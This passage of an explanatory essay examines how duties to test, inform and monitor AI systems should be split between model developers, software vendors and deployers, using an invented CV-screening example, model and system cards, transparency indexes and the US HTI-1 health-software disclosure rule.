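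*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, predicts that developers of AI agents will claim they couldn't have foreseen an injury because the exact chain of causes was new or obscure. It argues that accepting this defence would put responsibility in the wrong place.

Describing hazards more generally makes the combined rule workable, but the description can become too general. If knowing that "AI sometimes makes mistakes" were enough, every user would count as knowing every risk, and the knowledge requirement would exclude no one. A reasonable test is whether the party knows enough to identify a particular precaution. The chain passes because it knows enough to ask for typed CVs or check a sample of the photographed ones. It still doesn't know how often the model misreads dates, so the combined rule works better for the chain's duty to watch than for the duty to test.

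### The party that can weigh the risk most cheaply

The cheapest-avoider rule comes from the economics of accident law. American courts have long judged carelessness with a formula associated with the judge Learned Hand. A defendant is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident and *L* the loss if it happens. If a €1,000 check would have removed a 10 per cent chance of a €50,000 loss, failing to make the check was negligent, because €1,000 is less than €5,000.

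To use the formula, a court has to estimate all three quantities. In *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that the court instead decide only which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That party, the "cheapest cost avoider", then bears the loss. Calabresi and Hirschoff expected judges to find this easier, because the answer depends on which party knows more about the risks and the alternatives.

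They show why relative cost matters with an accident that would do $100 of damage. The person who might cause it could prevent it for $5, and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule, victims who were negligent recover nothing. The person who could spend $5 may therefore do nothing, expecting the victim to spend $50. If the victim does, preventing the accident costs $45 more than necessary. Money would be wasted in a similar way if every employer tested a model for a fault that its developer could have found once.

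Another of their examples fits the recruiter well. A worker may use a machine carelessly, but the employer may be better placed to weigh the risk, because it knows that workers are sometimes careless and can compare the machine with a safer one. Similarly, a recruiter who approves the filter's choices without reading them may be at fault, but the chain can learn from its records that recruiters tend to do this and can change the screen or the workload.

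The party best at weighing a risk is sometimes not the best at acting on it. Calabresi and Hirschoff say one then has to compare the advantages of each party. They suggest imagining that the loss falls on somebody at random, and asking whom that person would find it most worthwhile to pay to behave differently. If the supermarket had to bear the cost of every misread date, it would probably pay the model company to test date-reading and its own staff to look at the photographs.

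These invented figures illustrate the comparison. Testing whether the model misreads dates in ordinary scanned documents would cost the model company €50,000 once. If each of the 200 employers ran its own test for €5,000, the total would be €1,000,000. Other facts differ from site to site, such as how applicants photograph their CVs. Each employer could study its own applicants for €5,000, or €1,000,000 in total. The model company would need €20,000 per employer, or €4,000,000 in total, because it would have to arrange access and learn how each one hires.

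| Who does the work | Shared fact | Facts about each site | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company does both | €50,000 | €4,000,000 | €4,050,000 |
| Employers do both | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €2,000,000 |
| Model company tests the shared fact, employers study their own sites | €50,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,050,000 |

The split in the last row costs about half as much as leaving everything to the employers and about a quarter as much as leaving everything to the model company. The shared test would cost €50,000 either way with ten employers, and with fewer than ten it would be cheaper for them to run it themselves. Checking facts about each site costs the employers a quarter of what it would cost the model company, however many employers there are.

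The saving also requires the model company to share its test result with the 200 employers. Its test remains cheaper as long as informing each employer costs less than €4,750, which is the €950,000 saved divided by 200.

A cheap test may also be a poor one. Let *H* be the total harm that the fault would do at all 200 employers if nobody caught it. Suppose the model company's test would catch it half the time, since its test documents aren't CVs, and the employers' tests would catch it nine times out of ten. If only one side tests, the costs of testing and expected harm are

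model company: 50,000 + 0.5*H*

employers: 1,000,000 + 0.1*H*

The two are equal when *H* is €2,375,000. Below that, the model company should test. Above it, the better tests are worth the extra money. Comparing testing budgets alone would favour whichever firm had the least thorough test.

Brown reports that, while the EU was debating its AI Act, a group of European civil society organisations reached a similar split of duties without using figures. The organisations argued that moving all the obligations to companies further down the chain would make systems less safe, because those companies lack the skills and access to change a model. But they thought these companies were best placed to arrange human oversight and to test systems for their specific use.

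One weakness of the cheapest-avoider rule here is that the numbers are hard to get. Hand warned that the quantities in his formula could hardly be estimated in practice, and Calabresi and Hirschoff assume for the sake of argument that all the costs are measurable and comparable. The rule can tolerate large errors when the costs being compared are far apart. The model company's €50,000, for example, could be too low by a factor of almost twenty without changing the answer. The rule is less reliable when the costs are close, or when the harm is something like losing the chance of a job. That loss appears in no firm's accounts, so someone has to add it to the calculation deliberately.

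The other weakness is that Calabresi and Hirschoff were deciding who should pay for accidents, and a firm that pays for accidents may decide that preventing them isn't worth the money. They accept this, since their test is meant to leave that choice to the best-informed party. An oversight duty leaves less choice. If the chain must compare rejection rates every month, it can't skip a month because compensation would be cheaper. The rule is therefore a good guide to who should do a task, but requiring the task needs a separate justification.

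### Making the user answer whatever it knew

Data protection law largely ignores what the user knew. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, responsible for complying with the regulation's principles and for showing that it does. Reed and colleagues reason that a controller can't blame its AI, because choosing to use the AI was a decision about how to process the data.

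The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters, and the debt recovery that followed did people serious and lasting damage. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the cause was a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument, insisting that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

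The user rule has several advantages. A rejected applicant has one firm to complain to and doesn't have to work out which supplier misread a date. Because the firm can't plead ignorance, it has a reason to question its suppliers before it buys. The rule is also less strict in practice than it looks. Regulators often publish guidance and are more lenient with firms that follow it, and Reed and colleagues put the resulting standard at something like "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute obligation.

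But the supermarket doesn't learn that the model misreads dates just by being made responsible for the errors. It could demand the information in its contract, but, as Reed and colleagues point out, only if it understands enough to know what to demand. The rule is also expensive if each user responds by doing all its own testing. In the example above, the 200 employers would spend €1,000,000 finding out what the model company could have found out for €50,000.

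The user rule works better for deciding who must answer to the applicant or the regulator than for deciding who should do each task. Reed and colleagues themselves would keep the user as the primary responsible party but divide responsibility further according to what each supplier contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The supermarket would still answer for the rejected application, but the model company would have to answer for not sharing its file.

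### The incentive not to know

The main objection to tying duties to knowledge is that it rewards ignorance. If a firm must fix the faults it knows about, it can avoid that duty by not looking for them. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm with light monitoring can plausibly claim it didn't know about a fault, while careful monitoring produces evidence that can be used against the firm under several sets of rules. Their example is a bank whose financial regulator requires it to monitor for bias. If the bank finds bias, that finding could put it in breach of financial rules, the GDPR and the AI Act at once.

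The objection applies beyond regulated users. Rane (2026), in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that the parties who could foresee harmful AI behaviour, given time and resources, currently have the least incentive to do so. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young made a broader version of the point before the present wave of AI. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that Young thought a model of responsibility built on individual liability lets people excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know enough, were working for someone else, or were powerless within a larger process.

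Some more invented figures show how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a check for age bias costs the supermarket €5,000 and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a problem that costs €60,000 to fix. Looking costs, on average,

5,000 + 0.3 × 60,000 = €23,000

If the chain doesn't look, suppose a regulator has a 5 per cent chance of uncovering any problem and would impose a €200,000 penalty. Not looking then costs

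0.3 × 0.05 × 200,000 = €3,000

A chain that cared only about its own money would not look, and older applicants would bear the consequences.

One reply is that ignorance can itself be blameworthy. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) examines cases in which a person fails to learn something they should have learned, which Smith calls a "benighting act", and later does harm unknowingly because of that failure. In her example, a doctor who has not read the journal article reporting the danger gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. If the supermarket cancels its monthly check in January to save money and the filter hides older applicants in June, it may honestly not know about the problem in June, but it can still be to blame for cancelling the check.

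Philosophers disagree about whether the person is to blame for the later harm or only for the earlier failure. A bigger limitation for assigning duties is that Smith's account applies only if the person was wrong not to find out, as the doctor was in not reading the journal. Saying that someone in the supply chain should have run the check likewise assumes they had a duty to run it, so the account can't be used to assign that duty.

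A duty to inquire makes the chain responsible for what it could find out at reasonable cost as well as for what it knows, so it can no longer escape an oversight duty by staying ignorant. In the figures above, the chain saves €20,000 by not checking. If a regulator fines it for having no record of a check, the saving disappears once the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection exceeds €20,000. With a one-in-four chance of inspection, the fine would have to be more than €80,000.

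Regulators can also make it less risky for organisations to find problems. Under the enforcement policy of the UK's data protection regulator, quoted by Reed and colleagues, organisations that report their own problems and work to resolve them can expect credit when the regulator decides how to respond. If the chain expected a lighter response to bias it found and reported itself, it would have less reason to avoid looking. The leniency should depend on fixing the problem, or the chain could report the same bias every year without correcting it.

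A duty to inform reduces ignorance by requiring suppliers to pass on what they know. Once the model company has told the vendor about the misread dates, and the vendor has told the chain, neither the vendor nor the chain can claim it didn't know. But a supplier that must share what it knows has a reason to avoid finding faults, so a duty to inform needs to be paired with a duty to test. A supplier could also bury the one important fault in a hundred pages of trivial ones, so that the chain receives the warning but doesn't notice it.

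A firm can't obtain some facts at any reasonable price, perhaps because the supplier refuses to answer. The remaining option is to give the firm a duty not to deploy what it can't assess. Under that duty, a firm that doesn't know whether the filter can read photographed CVs can't use it for those CVs, and a vendor that won't say loses a sale.

Taken literally, this duty would rule out nearly every AI product, since nobody can assess one completely. It should specify a particular risk and a level of confidence that suits the harm. It should also allow for narrower use. For example, the chain might run the filter on typed CVs and have a person read the photographed ones. The duty should take account of the alternative too, because a tired manager reading two hundred CVs in an afternoon will also miss good applicants.

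Together these duties answer most of the objection, but only if someone checks compliance. If no inspector enforces the duty to inquire, the supermarket's incentives do not change.

### Gaps between many hands

Dividing the work among several firms may also create gaps. The model company and the vendor each run their own tests, and the chain watches its figures, but no one is responsible for faults in how the parts fit together. If such a fault causes harm, each firm can show that it did what its contract required.

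The philosopher Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too much responsibility rather than too little. He is concerned with answerability, which means owing the people affected an explanation and justification of what one did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. He starts with a lorry driver who does nothing wrong but, through bad luck, runs over a child. It would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with the driver. He owes them an account, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

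Kiener then extends this to AI. Carol designs a self-driving car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, and it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't reduce the other's.

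The missing-date fault has the same structure, since it arose only from the combination of the model, the vendor's formula and the chain's cut-off. If Kiener is right, all three firms owe the rejected applicant an answer, and none can excuse itself by blaming the other two.

This deals with the gap after the harm but not the one before it, since three firms may all owe an explanation even though none of them tested the parts together. Kiener also assumes the obligations his account needs, namely that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against its usual risks, and that each has specific obligations that fit their role and skills. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use his theory to determine which firm should have run the combined test. When a duty falls on everyone in the chain, each may also leave it to the others, which Brown calls a diffusion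 of responsibility.

Kiener recognises that it isn't feasible to make everyone who contributed answer, and that picking out a few of them would be arbitrary and unjust. Assigning duties in advance helps with both problems. If the vendor had agreed to test the complete product, questioning it first isn't arbitrary, and the others need to answer only if its explanation leads back to them. Kiener also thinks a party can take responsibility by declaring that it will, which gives others permission to hold it answerable. A vendor could add one sentence to its contract taking responsibility for faults that arise between components.

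Some tasks will still be missing from everyone's list. Buddeberg discusses the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a responsibility for discovering problems and for making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. For the hiring filter, this would give every party a modest duty to speak up when it notices that nobody is responsible for a necessary check. One named party should receive those reports and either do the work or find someone who will. The vendor is the most natural choice because it is the first to have both the model and the formula.

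### Firms that can't do what the rule asks

The party that could carry out a duty at the lowest cost may still be unable to do it. Brown warns that some companies supplying AI to customers, perhaps small British businesses, won't have the power, access or capability to deal with all the risks, and notes that suppliers further up the chain will often be larger and more powerful than the companies that buy from them. For example, a six-person software vendor may be the obvious firm to test the complete hiring product, but have nobody who knows how to design the test, no access to the model's internals and no bargaining power to change a large developer's standard contract.

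Brown's report is a rapid review of published work from 2023 and uses theoretical supply chains, so it can't show how many firms are in this position. The point matters even if only some are, because a firm that can't afford to carry out a duty will complete the paperwork without doing the test.

A small firm still shouldn't simply be let off, since applicants are no safer when the software screening their CVs comes from a small company. Calabresi and Hirschoff considered a similar problem, fearing that making drug manufacturers pay for rare injuries might eventually reduce their number or output, but they thought a government subsidy was a much better answer than removing liability. In the hiring case, several small vendors could share the cost of a test set or of an outside auditor of the kind Brown describes. The model company could give them free access for testing. If none of this is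 possible, the duty should go to the party that can perform it at the next-lowest cost, and the vendor should have to tell its customers what it hasn't tested.

### A decision procedure

The steps below use each rule for the duties where it works best, because no one rule suits them all. They start from a completed knowledge map and deal with one duty at a time.

1. **State the duty as a task.** Name the risk, the action and the date or event that triggers it. "Test whether the model reads dates correctly in photographed CVs before the spring campaign" is a task, and "ensure accuracy" is not.

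2. **List who knows enough, or could find out at reasonable cost.** Judge what is reasonable by the harm at stake. Leave a party on the list if it lacks the knowledge only because it chose not to look.

3. **Check who can act in time.** If a party on the list can also carry out the task, it is a candidate. If the knowledge is in one firm and the control in another, split the task. The model company must send the fault report to the vendor within a fixed number of days, the vendor must pass it to the chain, and the chain must act on it.

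4. **Compare the candidates' costs.** Include the harm that each party's test would miss and the cost of passing on the result. Facts that are the same for every customer will usually go to the developer or vendor, and facts about one site to the deployer.

5. **Check that the chosen party has the means.** It needs money, skilled staff, access and enough bargaining power to get answers. If it lacks any of these, provide it or choose the next-cheapest candidate.

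6. **If no party can do the task, restrict the use.** The deployer must leave the system switched off for that purpose, or confine it to cases where somebody can assess the risk. For the supermarket, that could mean typed CVs only.

7. **Name who answers to the people affected.** This will normally be the deployer, whoever does the work. Record which supplier it can turn to for an explanation, and who takes on tasks that turn out to belong to nobody.

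8. **Set a date to look again.** Repeat the steps when the model, the product or the use changes. The vendor's test of typed CVs was sufficient until the chain invited people to send photographs.

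## Writing the documents that developers pass on

Developers usually write a document to pass on what they know about a model's faults. They write it when they release the model, before they know who most of their customers will be. The vendor of the hiring filter therefore gets the same pages as a company that makes translation software. To act on them, the vendor needs details that are easy to leave out, such as what kind of documents the developer tested and whether it counted errors per date or per page.

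### From datasheets to system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets" in 2018. They took the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply components with a sheet of operating limits. A datasheet answers set questions about a dataset, including who collected it and why, what it contains and which uses it suits. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar short document for trained models. Their template has sections for intended use, test data, performance figures and caveats. They also wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups, and for combinations of groups, such as older women.

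A system card covers more than the model, because the product people use usually also contains standing instructions, filters and tools. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, describing what outside experts had got the model to do before release and what the company had changed. Other formats have multiplied, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists twelve, including "AI nutrition facts", usage cards and safety cases.

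Regulators, researchers, journalists and customers all read system cards. A software vendor may therefore find a long chapter on whether a model could help someone build a weapon but nothing on whether it can read a date.

### What each field lets the next party do

The name of the format matters less than whether each entry lets somebody carry out a duty. The table lists seven fields and the duty that each makes possible. (EU law requires some of this information for general-purpose models.)

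| Field | What the entry should contain | Duty it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Tasks the developer tested, and tasks it advises against | Integrator and deployer keep to those tasks, or test before going further |
| Test population | Whose documents, how many, from where and when | Deployer compares them with its own cases and tests where they differ |
| Error rates by group | Number tested and number wrong in each group, and which error | Deployer watches the same rates, with a baseline |
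| Known failure modes | What triggers the fault, how often, and how the output looks | Integrator adds a safeguard, operator rechecks those cases |
| Untested conditions | Foreseeable conditions that nobody has tried | Whoever introduces the condition tests it or avoids it |
| Version | Exact version tested, and which changes make the results obsolete | Integrator repeats its tests after a change |
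| Signs of failure | A number the next party can see, and the level at which to act | Deployer watches the number and stops the system if necessary |

Intended use is hard to specify for a general-purpose model, but the developer can still list the tasks it tested and the ones it advises against. "Suitable for document processing" is too vague for a vendor to know what was tested. A vendor that reads "not evaluated for ranking people" knows that the developer hasn't run that test and that it will have to run its own.

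Knowing the test population helps a deployer judge whether someone else's results apply to its own work. If the vendor tested the filter on 500 CVs from applicants for office jobs, the supermarket chain can see that its warehouse applicants may differ, since many will have short or irregular work histories. The chain then has a reason to run its own test and knows to include CVs like these.

A single error rate can mask a large difference between groups. Suppose the vendor tests the filter on 1,000 qualified applicants and it wrongly hides 60 of them (6 per cent). It hides 36 of the 900 applicants under 55 (4 per cent) and 24 of the 100 who are 55 or over (24 per cent). A chain that saw only the 6 per cent figure would have no particular reason to look at age. The vendor should also state which error it counted, because the share of qualified applicants who are hidden differs from the share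 of hidden applicants who are qualified.

Group sizes matter too. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors among *n* people is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A vendor that tested 20 applicants over 60 and found no errors can't rule out a true rate of about 14 per cent. With 300 applicants and no errors, it could rule out anything much above 1 per cent. "No errors found in older applicants" would be accurate in both cases, so the reader needs the number tested.

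When developers document a known failure, they tend to explain its cause but leave out what it looks like to the recruiter, who never sees the cause. If the model leaves a blank where it can't read a date, she can notice and open the original CV. But if it enters a plausible wrong year, nothing alerts her, and only the vendor or the chain can catch the error, by comparing a sample of CVs with what the model extracted.

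A blank space on a card may mean that the developer tested something and found no fault, that it never tested it, or that the question doesn't apply. Staufer and colleagues had to separate these cases when they catalogued AI agents, so they wrote "none found" where they found no public information, "none" where they confirmed an absence, and "not applicable" where the question was irrelevant. Developers could do the same in their documents. If the developer had written "not tested on phone photographs" on the card, the supermarket chain would have known this before it invited applicants to send such photographs.

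Because online models can change without notice, a product name isn't enough for the version field. The developer should give an exact identifier and say which changes would make the results obsolete. Signs of failure is the field that most often has no natural place in the documents. Mitchell's template has no separate section for it, probably because the template was designed to report finished tests. Without this field, parties along the chain can monitor the system every day and still not know which figures should concern them.

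### Rewriting a vague entry

Suppose the model company writes on its card, "Date extraction may be inaccurate; human review advised." The recruiter couldn't follow this advice, because the filter hides 200 applications each day and reading them all, at 20 an hour, would take ten hours.

The model company has the test results in its files, so it could have written the entry below. The figures are invented.

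| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Reading dates in scanned business documents in English |
| Version and date | Version 4.2, March 2026; results not valid for later versions |
| Test documents | 5,000 dates from invoices, letters and certificates |
| Errors, good scans | 120 of 4,000 dates (3 per cent) |
| Errors, poor scans (below 150 dots per inch) | 110 of 1,000 dates (11 per cent) |
| How errors look | Four in five are blanks, the rest are wrong years; no warning with either |
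| Not tested | CVs, handwriting, photographs taken with a phone |
| What to do | Treat a blank as "unknown" and check the original |
| Sign of failure | More than 40 blanks in 1,000 dates |

The vendor's first job is to convert the error rate, because it scores whole CVs and the model company counted single dates. If a typical CV has eight dates and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a good scan is

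1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22

A 3 per cent error rate for dates thus means that 22 per cent of CVs contain an error. The same calculation gives 61 per cent for poor scans. Errors probably cluster in the worst documents, which would make both figures lower in practice, but the vendor now knows the problem is too big to ignore. It also knows to change its scoring formula, which had been treating a missing date as a gap in employment.

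The recruiter needs these figures in yet another unit, minutes of checking. Suppose 40 of the 200 hidden applications came as good scans. About nine would contain a date error, and about seven of those would have at least one blank, which the product can flag on her screen. Checking those seven at three minutes each would take 21 minutes. The product can't flag the other two, where the model has put in a wrong year, so somebody still has to check a random sample. These numbers are provisional until the vendor tests real CVs, because the model company tested on invoices and letters.

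The threshold of 40 blanks also comes from the test results. In good scans the model leaves 2.4 per cent of dates blank (four-fifths of 3 per cent), or 24 in every 1,000. If errors are independent, the count would exceed 40 by chance in fewer than one batch in a thousand. When the supermarket starts accepting phone photographs and the count rises to 90, the vendor's software can raise an alarm in the first week, even though nobody upstream had tested the model on photographs.

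Each party therefore has to rewrite the warning for the next one. A vendor that forwards "3 per cent of dates" unchanged gives the supermarket an accurate figure that it can't use.

### How complete published documents are

Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing AI models. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. Vendors most need the sections on limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more weekly downloads. This suggests that users like good cards, but it doesn't show that they chose more suitable models as a result. The study is now mainly of historical interest, and many people who share models on such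 sites are not companies with customers to inform.

The main measure of what large developers disclose is a yearly index that scores them on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025).

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
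| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Part of the fall in 2025 may be because the researchers rewrote many indicators and scored several companies for the first time, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs gave figures for its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was among the top scorers. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37.

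Developers told the public least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and what effects the models have. They published plenty of test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. This matters to a vendor because a model that was trained on the test documents will do better on them than on new ones. The model company's 3 per cent could be an underestimate for that reason alone.

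The companies that mainly sell to other businesses did best, taking the top three places. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Business customers may be demanding better documents, or these companies may have less to hide; the scores can't distinguish between the two explanations. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. This suggests that developers may withhold some facts only because nobody has asked for them.

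The gaps are wider for finished products. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents, as of the end of 2025. They found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 entries (about 17 per cent), including 135 of the 240 on safety (56 per cent). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer could often read about the model's safety tests but not about tests of the product built on it. In the hiring example, there would be a card from the model company but nothing from the vendor about the scoring formula.

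The researchers used public documents and didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A missing entry therefore doesn't prove that the company never ran the test, and a paying customer might get more information under contract. Both indexes measure whether information exists but don't measure whether reading it improves anyone's decisions.

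### The US rule on hospital prediction tools

The United States made such documents a legal requirement for one kind of software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies the systems in which hospitals keep patient records. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified systems to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96 per cent had one in 2021. From January 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule, issued in January 2024, required makers of certified systems to give users a set of facts, called source attributes, about the predictive tools they supplied, such as alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

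Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, counts 31 attributes, including who built the tool and who paid for it, the patients it was meant for, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed, and how the maker would maintain and monitor it. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform*, a summary by a health technology society, says the descriptions had to be complete, up to date and in plain language. The software also had to let hospitals and other parties fill in the attributes themselves. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria* explains that organisations would use the list to judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The makers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

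Who paid matters more than it may seem. Nonalgorithmic compares it with a Medicare pilot in which AI vendors help decide whether to approve treatments and earn part of their fee from the savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84 per cent, reversing 22 of every 38 decisions not to approve. A buyer who knew how the vendor was paid would have known to expect errors to lean against approval.

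ONC proposed in December 2025 to remove the source attributes, less than a year after makers had to start providing them. It wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" of any doctor, nurse or administrator opening one (Federal Register, 2025). In 2024 it had estimated that helping hospitals choose better sepsis tools would save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now believed these benefits weren't appearing, and it had seen no published research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

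The lack of public reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hospital committee that reads a vendor's list and turns down a bad tool doesn't normally publish its decision, and ONC was looking for published results within months of the rule's start. For a different function, which helps clinicians combine medication lists from several sources, ONC cited the makers' own usage counts, such as the 66 million medications that Epic's customers had reconciled. A similar count for the source attributes would have been far more informative. The claim that clinicians lacked the time or training to read the attributes came from the software makers' trade body, the EHR Association, which had an interest in the answer. When ONC issued the final rule, the association said it was "pleased" that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations (EHR Association, 2026).

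ONC is nevertheless probably right that clinicians don't consult these documents at the bedside, since a nurse responding to a sepsis alert won't stop to look up the training data. But Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters argued the real readers were the hospital teams that buy tools, govern their use and look after safety. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, an online guide, gives this view some support, stating that the requirement led several major academic medical centres to adopt model cards for documenting clinical AI. If these commenters are right, ONC should have considered whether hospital teams read the documents, rather than whether clinicians did.

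The makers had a fairer complaint about unequal treatment. They had to publish the attributes and manage the risks, while technology companies selling similar tools outside the certified systems did not. Extending the rule to those companies could have fixed this, but ONC acknowledged that it lacked the legal power to do so.

ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven, according to its summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the final rule, issued in October 2026, removed only 14. ONC still dropped the source attributes and the risk-management duty. The $1.55 billion saving in the headline is for the whole rule, so we can't tell from it what the attributes cost.

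The change takes effect on December 28, 2026. After that, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic advises asking again with every model update. The timing is awkward for hospitals. In June 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the healthcare sector wanted the department's help evaluating AI tools. Many tools inside patient-record systems also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's medical device reviews, so hospitals may buy tools that no other federal agency has checked.

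### Why people can't use some documents

Software engineers had trouble with documentation long before AI. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which practitioners complained of insufficient, outdated and ambiguous documents, and others in which documents no longer matched the code. The paper reports on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, so its recommendations are informed opinion rather than test results. The experts wanted documents that describe the system accurately, are current, and are practical enough to help a competent person decide whether to allow, stop or reverse an AI agent's actions.

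Boilerplate is the easiest problem to spot. A sentence is boilerplate if it could appear unchanged on any other model's card, such as "outputs may reflect biases in the training data". It gives the vendor nothing to test and other parties in the supply chain nothing to monitor. Firms write such sentences because they are easy to write and never wrong. A buyer can ask the supplier to replace each one with a figure or with "not tested".

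Out-of-date documents are harder to recognise, because an old entry looks like a new one. If the vendor retests once a year and the model company changes the model every two months, the vendor's figures describe the current model for only two months in twelve. The vendor could link each test result to a version number and have its software hide the result, or mark it as old, when the version changes. For agents, Jenkins and colleagues would also specify which updates require a new assessment and who has the authority to withdraw approval in the meantime.

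Documents are long partly because they put everything in one place. A 200-page system card may suit a safety researcher, but the supermarket's buyer needs two pages and the recruiter needs one line. The recruiter's line, "Start date missing, check the original," should appear beside the CV when it applies. If ONC is right, clinicians ignored the source attributes because they would have had to stop work to look them up. The full test results should still be available so the vendor's engineers can check how the model company arrived at its figures.

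Suppliers can also use disclosure to shift blame. A warning such as "Human review advised" makes any error that gets through look like the recruiter's failure, although she would have needed ten hours a day to follow the advice. Whatever the warning's legal effect, the buyer can test it by asking who is supposed to do the review, what they should look for and how long it takes. If the supplier can't answer, it has assigned a duty without the knowledge needed to carry it out. Jenkins and colleagues similarly argue that logs and explanations support oversight only when they connect to specific duties and to somebody's power to intervene.

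### What developers have reason to withhold

Developers have some good reasons to leave out their training methods and the sources of their training data. These are commercial secrets, and the vendor can do most of its work without them. For example, it can test whether the model misreads dates without knowing the cause, but it does need to know if the developer trained on the same CVs that the vendor uses as a test.

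A precise list of faults can also help people exploit them. Once the vendor's formula treats a blank date as unknown and stops deducting points for it, an applicant with a long gap in employment could avoid losing points by sending a blurred scan. The public therefore shouldn't necessarily get the same document as the vendor. Publishing test questions is also risky, because a future model may train on them and then score well without having improved. The developer can describe the test and give a few examples while withholding the rest.

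Privacy also limits disclosure. Jenkins and colleagues describe a conflict between tracing errors and protecting personal data. They write that a medical agent has to leave a record that an investigator can follow, but that this record may contain intimate details about patients, so they suggest giving different people access to different parts of it. In the hiring case, the vendor could send counts and error rates to the others in the supply chain and let an auditor see the CVs behind them.

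A developer may also worry that reporting its system's 3 per cent error rate in reading dates will make it look worse than a rival that has never checked. Buyers can remove this disadvantage if enough of them treat a missing figure as "not tested" instead of as zero. The makers of certified health software had the same worry on a larger scale.

These reasons don't explain most of what is missing. Wan and colleagues found scores from 14 to 95 among companies that all have secrets to protect, and they conclude that the differences mainly reflect how much each company prioritizes transparency. IBM's high score isn't decisive, since a company that sells to cautious businesses may gain more from openness than one competing to build the most capable model. But the facts the vendor needs most, such as the error rate, the untested conditions and the version, reveal little about how the developer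 built the model.

A reasonable compromise would let the developer keep the cause of a fault secret but require it to disclose when the fault occurs, how often, and what it looks like. If the developer withholds even that, it should mark the entry "withheld" and give the reason and the name of someone who can see the information under a confidentiality agreement, so that the vendor knows there is something to ask about.

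## When a warning ends the supplier's duty

Once the model company has sent the vendor a precise warning about misread dates, it may think its part is done. Makers of drugs, chemicals and machine parts have similarly argued in US courts for decades that they told their customer about the danger and the customer should have protected everyone else. Courts decide these cases under product liability law, which covers when a maker or seller must compensate people its product has injured. That law doesn't determine who must run a test before an injury happens, but to apply it, courts have had to work out when a supplier may leave further precautions to somebody better informed.

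Most of these cases concern bodily injury, so a medical example fits them better than the hiring filter. Suppose another vendor puts the same model into software that reads scanned medical records and shows doctors when each patient last had a drug. A clinic buys the software. The model misreads "18 March" as "13 March", and a doctor gives the next weekly dose five days too soon.

### Four US doctrines

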